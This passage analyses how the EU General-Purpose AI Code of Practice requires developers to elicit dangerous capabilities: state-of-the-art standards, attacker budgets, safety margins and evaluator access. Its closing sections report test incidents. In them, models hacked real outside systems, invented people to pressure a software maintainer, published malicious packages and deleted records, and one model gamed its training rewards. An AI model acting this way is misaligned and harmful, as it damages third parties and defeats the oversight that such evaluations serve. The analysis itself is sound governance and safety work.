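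Appendix 3.2 measures a developer's method against the forefront of the field. It does not use the phrase "best efforts", which the Code uses in Measure 3.5 for monitoring released models to gather information for the developer's forecasts of when it will reach higher risk tiers. A best-efforts duty depends on what the company could have done with its staff and money. Under Appendix 3.2, a small evaluation team's hard work does not excuse a developer whose method is two years out of date. The appendix can also be more lenient than a best-efforts duty, because a rich developer that reaches the state of the art has met the general standard even if it could easily have done more.

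### How the wording changed between drafts

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, gave developers a test for whether their elicitation was sufficient. It presumed that elicitation was state-of-the-art if the developer's combination of techniques matched the best-known combination for that model or comparable ones. The comparison included techniques used inside companies and those that outsiders had documented and could reproduce.

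An official could have checked much of this by comparing the developer's account of its method with the best published one. For example, once Palisade had published its method for InterCode-CTF, a developer still using an older one could not have claimed the presumption for that test. Failing to match the published method would not have proved a breach, because the developer could still have argued that its own method was good enough.

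"Best-known" would also have caused disputes, because a combination that works well on one set of tasks can do badly on another, as Palisade found in its second contest. Comparing combinations rather than single techniques was still sensible, since techniques can interfere with one another.

The second draft used a different test for evaluation methods in general. A method was state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators of a model's capabilities, propensities or effects. Applying this test strictly would have required a survey, and because there is no register of AI safety researchers, someone would have had to decide whom to include. Such a survey is possible, though, and it would have left the decision to people who are mostly not responsible for the product. The draft excluded "saturated" benchmarks, on which models already score near the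 maximum, and any method that the AI Office had listed as insufficiently rigorous. Developers also had to review their evaluations at least every six months. For safety frameworks, the draft used another definition, under which a framework could follow the state of the art without being the most thorough or the most conservative.

The third draft, of March 2025, moved the definition to a glossary and changed who decided which methods qualified. A method was now state of the art if "relevant industry consensus", judged objectively and reasonably, or guidance from the AI Office placed it at the forefront. The drafters also dropped the presumption for the best-known combination. They listed four major changes to the elicitation measure, including the removal of numerical targets for engineering hours, but did not mention the presumption. They also set a new goal of eliciting the "upper limit"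 of a model's current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities. This goal was demanding but hard to enforce, because nobody can observe the upper limit.

| | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as state of the art | For evaluations, what most AI safety researchers would accept | Industry consensus or AI Office guidance | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |
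| Presumption that elicitation is sufficient | For the best-known combination of techniques | None | None |
| Goal | To elicit capabilities "appropriately" | The "upper limit" of current and foreseeable capabilities | The full range that "can likely be attained" |
| Duty on sandbagging | "Striving" to use methods that minimise it | Minimise the risk | Minimise the risk, with at least state-of-the-art techniques |
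| AI Office list of inadequate methods | Yes | Yes | No |
| Less effort for smaller risks | Yes | Yes | Only as a general principle |

The final text is stricter than the second draft but harder to apply. An official no longer has a specific combination of techniques to compare with the developer's, a group whose opinion is decisive, or a list of methods that automatically count as inadequate. The AI Office can restore some of this through guidance, since signatories accept that the Code is to be read together with any guidance on the AI Act. In a statement published with the final Code, the drafters asked the Office to issue such guidance continually.

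Compliance became easier to check in other respects. The third draft listed examples of techniques in material for a possible recital, while the final Code puts them in the binding sentence, so an official can ask why a developer left one out. The Model Report must describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities. Signatories must also be able to justify, on request, their choice of a particular state-of-the-art method, though this duty does not clearly extend to every method they rejected.

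Even after release, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The Code gives a material improvement in evaluation methods as an example. So if someone publishes a scaffold that doubles scores on a relevant test, a developer may have to retest a model it has already released.

### Who decides what the state of the art is

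The AI Act has the same gap. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the Act makes evaluation a legal obligation without fixing its technical meaning, which leaves providers to define it while the methods are still in dispute. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, writes in the institute's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI have more than one reasonable interpretation.

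The most developed proposal is an April 2026 memo by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the think tank The Future Society and other organisations. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue that provider practice alone cannot set the state of the art. They reason from the glossary that if best practice is what providers accept, and the state of the art goes beyond it, something other than providers' acceptance must validate a method. They assign this role to a wider community of scholars, civil society and independent experts. They would let anyone, including companies, advance the state of the art if the claim holds up under peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of experts.

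The argument refutes the view that a method counts only once the industry has adopted it. It does not prove that outside experts must have the final word, because a method can go beyond common practice before anyone outside the company has examined it. The Act's milder wording for high-risk systems also gives the memo some support. It refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and recurs in Article 8, as CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, quotes it. The Code's definition leaves out "generally acknowledged", so a method probably does not need general acceptance to count.

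Eder and colleagues propose three criteria, which they base on precedents in EU law:

- **Availability:** providers can feasibly adopt the method now. Partial disclosure may be enough if full publication would create a security risk or make the method less effective.
- **Proportionality:** the method offers the best trade-off between effectiveness and burden, with more demanding methods justified where risks are high or uncertain.
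- **Verifiability:** people other than the provider can scrutinise the claim, which requires clear documentation and, for experiments, reproducible results.

Proportionality is the hardest of these to apply. The memo places state-of-the-art methods on the "optimal frontier" of effectiveness and burden. In the usual economic sense, a method is on the frontier if no other method is at least as effective with less burden, or more effective with the same burden. Many methods can meet that test at once, so the frontier may include both a cheap test with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a more expensive, more revealing one with 50 million. This rules out wasteful methods, but the size of the risk has to determine which of the remaining ones a developer must use. The choice looks easy for hacking, since even the larger budget costs a big developer very little, but it will be harder for expert-led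 biology tests.

The Code's wording also counts against including cost in the definition of "state of the art." The Code defines the term as the forefront, without mentioning cost, and deals with proportionality in a separate recital. If the definition included cost, a developer could call a weaker method "state of the art" because the strongest was expensive. It would be clearer to identify the strongest available method first and then ask whether the risk justifies its cost.

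In its memo, The Future Society (2026) proposes that the AI Office announce which measures are state of the art. Experts would look for gaps in current practice, anyone could submit evidence for a better method, and the Office would assess that evidence, with help from the Act's scientific panel in contested cases. The Office would keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. A taskforce of signatories already passes such information to providers, but a register would also inform outside researchers. For elicitation, the register could restore much of what the second draft's presumption offered if the Office updated it often enough, which could mean every few months for hacking capabilities.

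Industry groups put more weight on legal certainty. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the science and standards of AI evaluation as "nascent". It asks for criteria on evaluators' qualifications to stay optional until verifiable standards exist, and objects to mandatory external assessment partly because few experts can do it. The submission does not discuss elicitation techniques directly, but the same reasoning would support letting developers choose their own. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, also pro-industry, calls for a clear, practical and proportionate text that stays within the AI Act.

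The AI company Hugging Face raised a more specific difficulty in its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft. It argued that for risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of control, there was no established scientific consensus against which a developer could prove it had been diligent. This argument is strong for manipulation, where evaluators disagree even about what to measure, but much weaker for hacking, where researchers have compared scaffolds, token budgets and numbers of attempts on the same exercises. Immature science is a good reason not to prescribe particular techniques in the Code, but it does not justify letting each company judge its own methods, since some method will be the best available even in a young field.

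Industry practice is also an uneven guide. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five of them for most of the third draft's safety and security measures. That suggests the draft mostly asked for measures that some leading companies already described. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had similarly judged even that draft's most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies. However, most of the developers that the Future of Life Institute compared had disclosed nothing about elicitation, so a consensus drawn from all of them could have set a very low standard.

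The AI Office enforces the Act, so for now it decides in practice what counts as state-of-the-art elicitation, subject to review by the EU's courts. It can consult anyone, but a signatory has no official list to check before it begins testing.

### A better method that only one company knows

Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 40% of a set of hacking exercises. Its newest model solves 30% with the best published method and 45% with an unpublished scaffold that the company built for its own engineers. Must the company use its own scaffold in the official test? And has a competitor that knows only the published method fallen short by not using the scaffold?

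Under the second draft, the company could not have relied on the presumption without using its scaffold, because the comparison included techniques in internal use. Under the third draft, the published method might have counted as state of the art, because the industry could not have formed a consensus around a secret technique. But the company would have known that 30% was not the "upper limit" of the model's current capabilities, so reporting that figure would have breached that part of the measure.

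The final Code is less explicit. A secret scaffold can be at "the forefront of technology", because the definition does not require publication. Under the memo's criteria, however, a method is not yet state of the art if no outsider can scrutinise it, and it is not available to competitors if they cannot obtain it. This protects competitors, which should not be liable for ignoring a method they had no means of knowing about. But if the same criteria applied to the company that owns the scaffold, it could keep its best method secret and report the lower score obtained without it.

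Other parts of the Code should prevent this. The company has already attained 45%, so a test that stops at 30% does not measure the range that "can likely be attained". A developer that sets aside a method it knows to be better is also not minimising under-elicitation. The Code further requires signatories to interpret its provisions in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The best reading is therefore that the published state of the art is the minimum for everyone, and that each developer must also use any better method it already has.

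This reading makes the duty heavier for companies that are good at elicitation, which might discourage developers from looking for better methods. The effect is probably small for scaffolds, which companies build anyway to make their products more useful. It could be larger for methods with no commercial value, such as training a model to answer questions about pathogens.

The competitor's own model may still be more capable than its tests show. The AI Office may learn of the scaffold from the first company's Model Report, but confidentiality rules restrict what it can pass on. The Office might be able to announce that published methods understate performance on this kind of test by about 15 points, without revealing how it knows. The competitor could then widen its safety margin, which the Code already requires to account for under-elicitation.

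## Matching the means of attackers and the conditions of normal use

Besides the general standard, Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's Code sets two minimum requirements. Signatories must match the elicitation capabilities of misuse actors, the people or groups who would use the model to cause the harm in a given risk scenario. Signatories must also match the model's expected context of use, for example by giving it the scaffolding and tools it will have in real products.

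A signatory that assumes an unskilled attacker must still use state-of-the-art elicitation, so the requirement to match attackers' means adds something only where attackers could do more than that general standard demands. An intelligence agency might have methods that no laboratory has published, but more often attackers would use familiar methods on a larger scale. The general standard helps an evaluator choose a scaffold but gives less guidance on whether to run it ten times or ten thousand, which the evaluator can decide based on the attacker's resources.

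The first requirement is of little use for assessing loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, because a model can escape human direction without a malicious user. For that risk, the general standard and the context of use have to determine how much elicitation effort is required.

### Who chooses the attacker

Each signatory specifies the attacker in the risk scenarios it writes. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, in appropriate number and detail, but does not list any attackers that the scenarios must include.

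A developer assessing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon might consider two attackers. One is a student with a chatbot subscription and no laboratory training, who could do little more than rephrase questions. The other is a funded group with three biologists and a programmer that could fine-tune a model on scientific papers, connect it to specialist software and check its answers. Both scenarios are plausible, but matching the group's means takes far more work.

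The choice of attacker also affects which abilities are worth testing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) works through a case in which the attackers are software developers inside the target organisation. They can already program and know the basics of its systems, so the evaluation focuses on whether the model makes them better at cyberattacks. For an attacker with no technical training, help with ordinary programming might matter more.

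The Code partly limits which attackers signatories can choose to consider. For weapons and cyberattacks, its description of the risk covers both lowering the barriers for malicious actors, which largely concerns amateurs, and increasing the harm they can do, which largely concerns experts. A developer that considered only one group would miss much of the risk. Risk modelling must be at least state of the art, and the Model Report must describe its results, so an official can see which attackers the developer considered.

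Objecting to the choice is harder, because the official has to argue about who might attack and with what resources. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the best evidence on states is secret. Developers may not disclose much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 75% for linking its effort to attackers' resources, but finds that the company describes those resources in too little detail.

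The European Commission's second draft of the Code required signatories to match the "realistic" elicitation capabilities of "potential" misuse actors. The final text drops both adjectives and refers to actors relevant to the scenario. Under the draft, a developer could have conceded that a state might attack but argued that it would not realistically spend a year eliciting a chatbot's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart give some support to this argument. They write that if a model is not much better than people, sophisticated attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals without it, but that this changes once a model offers new abilities or cheap large-scale automation.

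The final wording makes this argument harder to use once the scenario includes an attacker, because the test must then match what the attacker can do. But the developer can use the same argument earlier to justify leaving the state out of the scenario. Dropping "realistic" therefore makes the duty somewhat stricter and the choice of scenario more important. It may also have taken away a basis for officials to reject a test that portrays the attacker unrealistically.

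### From an attacker's budget to a test budget

The Code gives figures for one kind of attacker in its rules on security, but not in its rules on elicitation. Signatories must protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft, and must name the attackers they are guarding against. Those attackers must include "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target organisation.

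The definition closely follows the third of five classes of attack in a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on securing model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full scale.

Suppose the AI Office applied the €1 million definition to elicitation. Paying ten people €10,000 a month for six months would cost €600,000, leaving €400,000 for computing. If we assume that each attempt at a hacking task costs €20 (AISI's long runs cost about $10 on average), that would pay for 20,000 attempts, compared with the ten that a typical test might make. A model with a 1-in-5,000 chance of breaking into a particular system on each attempt would succeed in only 0.2% of ten-attempt tests, while the attacker would have a 98% chance of getting in.

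The last column of the table applies the same price and the same 40% share for computing to all of RAND's classes, and counts one dollar as one euro.

| RAND's class of operation | People | Time | Budget | Hypothetical attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | several days | $1,000 | 20 |
| Opportunistic professional | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 | 200 |
| Crime syndicate | 10 | several months | $1 million | 20,000 |
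| Leading state-sponsored group, standard operation | 100 | a year | $10 million | 200,000 |
| Top state, highest priority | 1,000 | years | $1 billion | 20 million |

A developer's choice to assume an amateur attacker or a top state thus changes the test budget by a factor of a million. It also matters whether the budget covers one exercise or the whole test. An attacker can spend all 20,000 attempts on one target, but an evaluator with 100 exercises would need €40 million to make that many attempts at each.

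Even then, matching the attacker's attempts would prove little. If all 20,000 failed, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate was below about 0.015%. At that rate, an attacker would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 20,000 attempts. To show with the same confidence that this chance was no more than 5%, the evaluator would need about 1.17 million failures in a row, which would cost more than €23 million for a single target.

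This calculation supports Barnett and Thiergart's argument that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is closer to the Code, since it looks for capabilities that an attacker could probably reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting or computing. The Code's word "match" sets only a minimum, so it is compatible with either view. Evaluators can also get ahead of attackers with less effort than it takes to repeat failed attempts. They can use helpful-only versions of the model, which attackers may lack. They can also score intermediate milestones, as the Google DeepMind paper recommends, to distinguish a model that fails at the last of ten steps from one that fails at the first.

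The €1 million figure could be too low for elicitation. It leaves out states, which might spend far more. It also describes a single operation, and RAND notes that at least one success is more likely when there are many such operations. Elicitation adds to this problem because one group can publish a scaffold or a prompt for others to use. RAND also warns that for attackers with existing infrastructure, the extra cost of one more attack is much lower than the total cost of developing it. A group that already has a good hacking scaffold could spend nearly its whole budget on running it.

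The figure could equally be too high. An amateur seeking help with a pathogen does not have ten professionals or €1 million, and an attacker with that much money might need most of it for equipment and materials. Even a rich attacker could not try 20,000 laboratory protocols. A fixed sum also buys different amounts of testing as the price of computing changes. It makes sense to borrow the form of the definition, which specifies staff, time and money, but set separate figures for each scenario.

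### Interfaces, downloads and stolen weights

An attacker's options also depend on how they access the model. Through a chat window or a programming interface, they can write prompts, build scaffolds and make repeated attempts, but they can usually retrain the model only if the developer sells a fine-tuning service. The developer can limit queries, and may notice and close an account that someone repeatedly uses to try to break into computers, although attackers can spread their attempts over several accounts. These controls reduce the risk from the product without changing what the model can do. The Model Report must therefore compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited".

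If a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and run it without query limits or monitoring. Barnett and Thiergart write that attackers are then in essentially the same position as evaluators. A developer could hardly match these attackers without also fine-tuning the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Attackers can also keep the weights and apply methods that appear years after the developer's test.

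Someone who steals the weights can use the same techniques as someone who downloads them, but far fewer groups can steal them, and those that can are probably also better than average at elicitation. Which attackers a developer's tests should match therefore depends partly on its security. If a developer protects its weights only against the €1 million attacker, it should assume that a well-funded state could obtain them, and test accordingly. Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators who rely on fine-tuning or other access that attackers lack keep that advantage only while the weights stay secure. Some experts believe that determined states could already steal them.

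An official could check this part of a Model Report for consistency, because the report must describe both the attackers that the security measures are meant to stop and how the developer elicited the model. If the measures are meant to stop states but the developer tested only what amateurs could elicit, the developer would need to explain the mismatch.

The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer of an exempt model then cannot cite the secrecy of its weights as a reason to leave fine-tuning out of its testing. This will rarely matter much, because an attacker would do better to download the more capable model.

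### Matching normal use

The second minimum requirement covers the systems into which companies plan to build the model or are considering building it. It also covers systems that currently use similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way.

For example, a developer might test a model's hacking ability with one agent and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, while selling a coding product in which several agents work for hours with internet access. The test would not match the expected use, even if no attacker in the scenario could build such a product. Attackers could subscribe to it instead. The requirement to match expected use is therefore a useful check on the requirement to match attackers' means. It is also easier to enforce, because an official can compare the product's public documentation with the set-up in the Model Report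 without knowing anything about criminals or spies.

"Similar models" can include those of other companies. The glossary defines the term by what a signatory can assume about a model's capabilities from public or private information. If customers connect a rival's model to a command line and a search engine, the developer of a similar model must test its own with equivalent tools unless it can rule out such use, and it can rule out very little if it publishes the model's weights.

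The weak point is that the rule covers only the other systems the signatory knows about, which gives developers a reason not to ask. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing information gaps between the companies that make models, those that build systems from them and those that use the systems. A model developer may not know that a customer's customer has connected its model to industrial machinery. The second draft addressed part of this problem by requiring developers that did not build systems themselves to use their licence terms to make customers evaluate the model in a representative system. The final Appendix 3.2 has no such rule, but signatories must monitor released models and update the Model Report if integrations change materially.

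Tools and scaffolding are only part of the context. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small vending business. An improved version did much better in the company's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, apparently because the users were different. The experiment concerned reliability rather than dangerous capabilities, but it suggests that a test with cooperative users could misjudge a model that will face manipulative ones. The second draft also mentioned languages. The final text gives only scaffolding and tools as examples, though its wording leaves room for more.

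### Whether a safety margin can replace effort

A test that meets both requirements can still understate a model's capabilities, so Measure 4.1 requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation, capability gains after the assessment and the possibility that attackers will get around the safeguards. The final Code changed the "considerable" margin required in the second draft to an "appropriate" one. Neither version gives a number, but signatories must give details of the margin in the Model Report and justify their decision to proceed.

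Under the simplest form of the rule, a developer may proceed if *S* + *m* < *T*, where *S* is the measured score, *m* is the margin and *T* is the danger threshold. If we ignore the safeguards, *m* is large enough if it is at least *g* + *h*, where *g* is the elicitation gap and *h* is later gains. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the model scores 30% and the margin is 15 points. The total is 45%, so the developer releases the model. If a better scaffold would have raised the score to 52%, the gap alone was 22 points and the margin was too small.

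Nobody knows *g*, but the Code suggests one way to estimate it, by considering the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". For instance, a developer could retest five older models with current methods and find that their scores had risen by 4, 6, 9, 12 and 21 points. A margin equal to the average, 10.4 points, would have covered three of the five, and a margin of 21 would have covered them all. This method is much better than a guess, but the retests may also have missed some of the models' capabilities, and newer models may gain more from better elicitation, as they have from larger token budgets.

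Large gaps also make the margin unworkable. If the threshold is 50%, a margin wide enough to cover Palisade's 52-point gain with GPT-4o would block even a model that scored zero.

A margin works best when evaluators understand the source of the gap. If a score rises steadily with the token budget, they can extrapolate the curve and add the expected gain. They can't do this for a technique they haven't thought of, and adding a fixed number of points to the score would not reveal it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. The paper concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

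According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers have also used another kind of buffer, measured in months or in "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for better methods. Developers use these buffers to prepare safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, so the buffers mainly address later capability gains. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that even this works reliably, because warning signs may not appear before the dangerous ability does. A better elicitation method could raise performance on the warning tests and the dangerous task at the same time.

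Under the Code, a wide safety margin cannot excuse weak elicitation, because Appendix 3.2 and Measure 4.1 impose separate duties. In practice, though, the two duties affect each other. Barnett and Thiergart note that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit from the model. An evaluator who has matched the relevant attackers' means therefore needs a smaller margin than one who has not. This limit does not apply to loss of control, because a model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

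With a fixed margin, developers would still benefit from trying less hard. A margin that shrinks as the evidence of effort improves could reverse this incentive. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the AI Office expects developers to add 25 points to the score from a basic test, but only 10 to the score from a thorough one. A model that scores 28% in the basic test would fail, because its total would be 53%. If thorough elicitation raised its score to 36%, the total would be 46% and the developer could release it. If it raised the score to 45%, the total would be 55% and the model would still fail.

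## Which version of the model must be tested, and with what access

Even thorough elicitation reveals little about a model's danger if the evaluator tests the wrong version. A company that sells a model under one name may have a chat version that refuses harmful requests, a version for programmers that can use a command line, a helpful-only version for its own testers and a more advanced version that only its researchers use. The same hacking test could give a different score for each.

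### What counts as the model

Under the glossary of the European Commission's Code, one model can have many versions, which differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and versions that are "used widely". The list is a minimum, so a signatory may also have to include, for example, a version it fine-tuned on biology papers for a single customer.

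Testing the most advanced version shows the most the model can do, and testing its counterpart without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after bypassing them. A widely used version may be weaker than either, but it reaches more people, and customers may have connected it to tools that the other versions lack.

A signatory does not have to run every test on every version, because the glossary refers to the relevant versions "as the context requires". For a capability test, the most efficient choice is usually a helpful-only version with the best tools, since a version with more safeguards will rarely score higher. This holds only if the two versions have had similar training. If a company made its helpful-only version in March and kept training the released version until June, the released version may be better at hacking. The definition addresses this by requiring the version without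 safeguards to correspond to the most advanced version.

### Access for the teams that run the tests

Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model. This includes access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations (such as a helpful-only version, if one exists) and, as appropriate, to technical signals from inside the model.

Logits are the raw scores from which a model chooses its next token. If a model picks the wrong command but its logits gave the right one a 5% chance, the evaluator can calculate that fifty attempts would have a 92% chance of including the right command at least once. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it works, and they might show that it has recognised a test without mentioning it. Gradients show how small changes to the model or its input would change the output, so evaluators need them for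 fine-tuning and for some automated searches for better prompts. Chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, help an evaluator tell whether the model misunderstood the task or lacked the skill.

These signals can be inconclusive. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed several cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, partly by examining the models' activations. The analysis gave only weak evidence that what one model wrote about its situation differed from its internal state.

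The words "as appropriate" clearly apply to the internal signals. They may also apply to the version with the fewest safeguards, which comes later in the same sentence. Even if they do, access to that version is appropriate wherever refusals would hide what the model can do. Appendix 3.4 does not require a company to build a helpful-only version, because it asks for one only "if it exists". But the company must still minimise under-elicitation, so without one it would have to overcome refusals in some other way.

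### Access for outsiders after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 separately requires the signatory to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to help monitor it. This access must cover the released version that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

| | Evaluation teams in the full assessment (Appendix 3.4) | Outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) |
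|---|---|---|
| Most capable released version | Yes | Yes |
| Matching version with the fewest safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| More advanced unreleased version of the same model | Yes, if it contributes to the risk | No |
| Chains of thought | As appropriate | Yes, if available |
| Activations, gradients and logits | As appropriate | Not listed |

A signatory can provide this access through an API, on its own premises or hardware, or by letting people download the weights. Through a basic API, outsiders could build scaffolds and make many attempts, but they could not fine-tune the model unless the signatory offered that too. Without fine-tuning, they could detect only some kinds of under-elicitation.

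Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, and may set stricter ones for access to the version without safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. One rule forbids evaluators from intentionally using their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety, so an evaluator whose test agent caused harm by accident would not break it.

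### A stronger model that never leaves the company

If a company sells one model and uses a stronger version of it only to write its own code, it must still include the stronger version in the full assessment as the most advanced version. Internal use counts because the Code's definition of "use" covers use by the signatory itself.

The duty is much weaker if the stronger model is a separate one. A purely internal model never reaches the market, so it never triggers the full pre-release assessment. It also has no Model Report, so no report update can trigger a full assessment later.

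The Code does not explain how to tell a new version from a new model. It seems reasonable to count a model as a version if the company made it by training the released model further, and as a separate model if the company trained it from scratch. The distinction is harder to draw when the company releases a small model that it trained to imitate its large internal one. The two are closely related, but customers of the small model cannot use the large model's abilities, so the large one probably counts as separate.

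The company still has some duties regarding a separate internal model. It must run lighter checks during development, investigate further if the results warrant it, and continue to develop or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. In the Model Report for its released model, it must also outline how its more advanced models may differ. But the lighter checks can use weak elicitation, and without a release to trigger a full assessment, a dangerous internal model might never be tested with stronger elicitation.

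This gap has become more serious since the drafters finished the Code. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. One of the models that broke into outside systems in Anthropic's tests was an internal research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5.

### Checkpoints, new tools and longer reasoning

A company might run its full tests on a late checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and release the final version as soon as training ends. The Code lets signatories reuse parts of a model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", so the company would have to show that the last stretch of training had made no material difference.

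A few days of training can change a model enough to matter. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 because the model had begun to game its rewards. This was a change in behaviour rather than skill, but the elicitation duty covers both.

Retesting the final version on a small set of tasks may not be enough. Suppose the danger threshold is 50%, and both the checkpoint and the final version solve 38 of 100 tasks. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so the final version's true success rate could be above the threshold. With 1,000 tasks, the margin would fall to about 4 points.

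Under Measure 7.6, a signatory may have to update its Model Report after release, for example if the model's capabilities change materially through further training, additional tools or more test-time compute. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update and the full assessment behind it before offering the change to customers.

A longer reasoning mode could easily qualify, because larger token budgets greatly improved the best recent models' results in AISI's hacking tests. A developer that had tested its model only at a low budget would then have to test it again before selling a much higher one.

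The signatory could avoid the second assessment by testing the longer mode the first time. It will often have to, because Appendix 3.2 already requires tests to match the uses that the signatory plans or is considering. Measure 7.6 therefore matters most for unplanned features and for changes that other people make. If customers connect the model to powerful new tools, the signatory must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the change. Customers may be using the model with those tools throughout that time.

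Small changes can add up to a material one. If a company adds ten tools in a year and each raises the score by two points, no single addition looks material, but the total is 20 points. A company should therefore compare each new version with the last one it tested fully, not with the previous version.

Signatories must update the Model Reports of their most capable released models at least every six months, based on a full assessment. They can skip the update if the model has not changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month. Better elicitation methods can still require an earlier update, even for an unchanged model.

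### Models that qualify for fewer checks

Between full assessments, signatories choose when to run the lighter checks and must justify the schedule in their safety frameworks. They might run one each time training compute doubles or before giving a model access to more tools.

The Code also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full assessment. The signatory must know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The other model can then qualify for a given risk if three conditions hold:

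- the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm;
- its benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- no known difference between the two is likely to increase the risk materially.

For that risk, the signatory can then skip outside evaluation before release and need not give outsiders free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates. None of these provisions expressly exempts the signatory from running its own tests, although it might argue from the principle of proportionality that those tests can be smaller.

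The Code's wording suggests that a signatory must fully elicit the model in the benchmarks that support this status. The signatory must run them "pursuant to Measure 3.2", which requires evaluations to follow Appendix 3, including the elicitation standard. Against this reading, the Code calls the benchmarks "light-weight", and a signatory gains little from an exemption if it has to do most of the work to qualify. But a benchmark can be light because it has few tasks and automatic scoring, even if the evaluator gives the model good tools and enough attempts.

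The purpose of the comparison also supports full elicitation. Suppose the reference model scores 40% after months of work on its scaffold, and a new model scores 38% with a plain prompt. The new model appears safer, but it might score 60% with the same scaffold. A company that wants the exemption therefore benefits from testing the new model less thoroughly than the reference model.

Giving both models the same small budget does not solve this. They might both score 30% at 2.5 million tokens, while at 50 million the older model reaches 35% and the newer one 55%. This is a realistic concern because AISI found that recent progress looks steeper at larger budgets. The evaluator should therefore use the best current methods on both models, including any that suit only the newer one. The Code also requires a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors, but in this example it would have to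 be 20 points to cover the difference between the models at 50 million tokens.

### Whether such tests are too dangerous to require

The main objection to these rules is that testing a capable model with powerful tools and no safeguards can cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In July 2026, a test at a government institute came close to doing so. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. They had allowed internet access so the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

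Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs were among those. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

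The incidents that Anthropic assessed in September affected outside systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic's first search of its records missed an incident from January, which came to light only in August.

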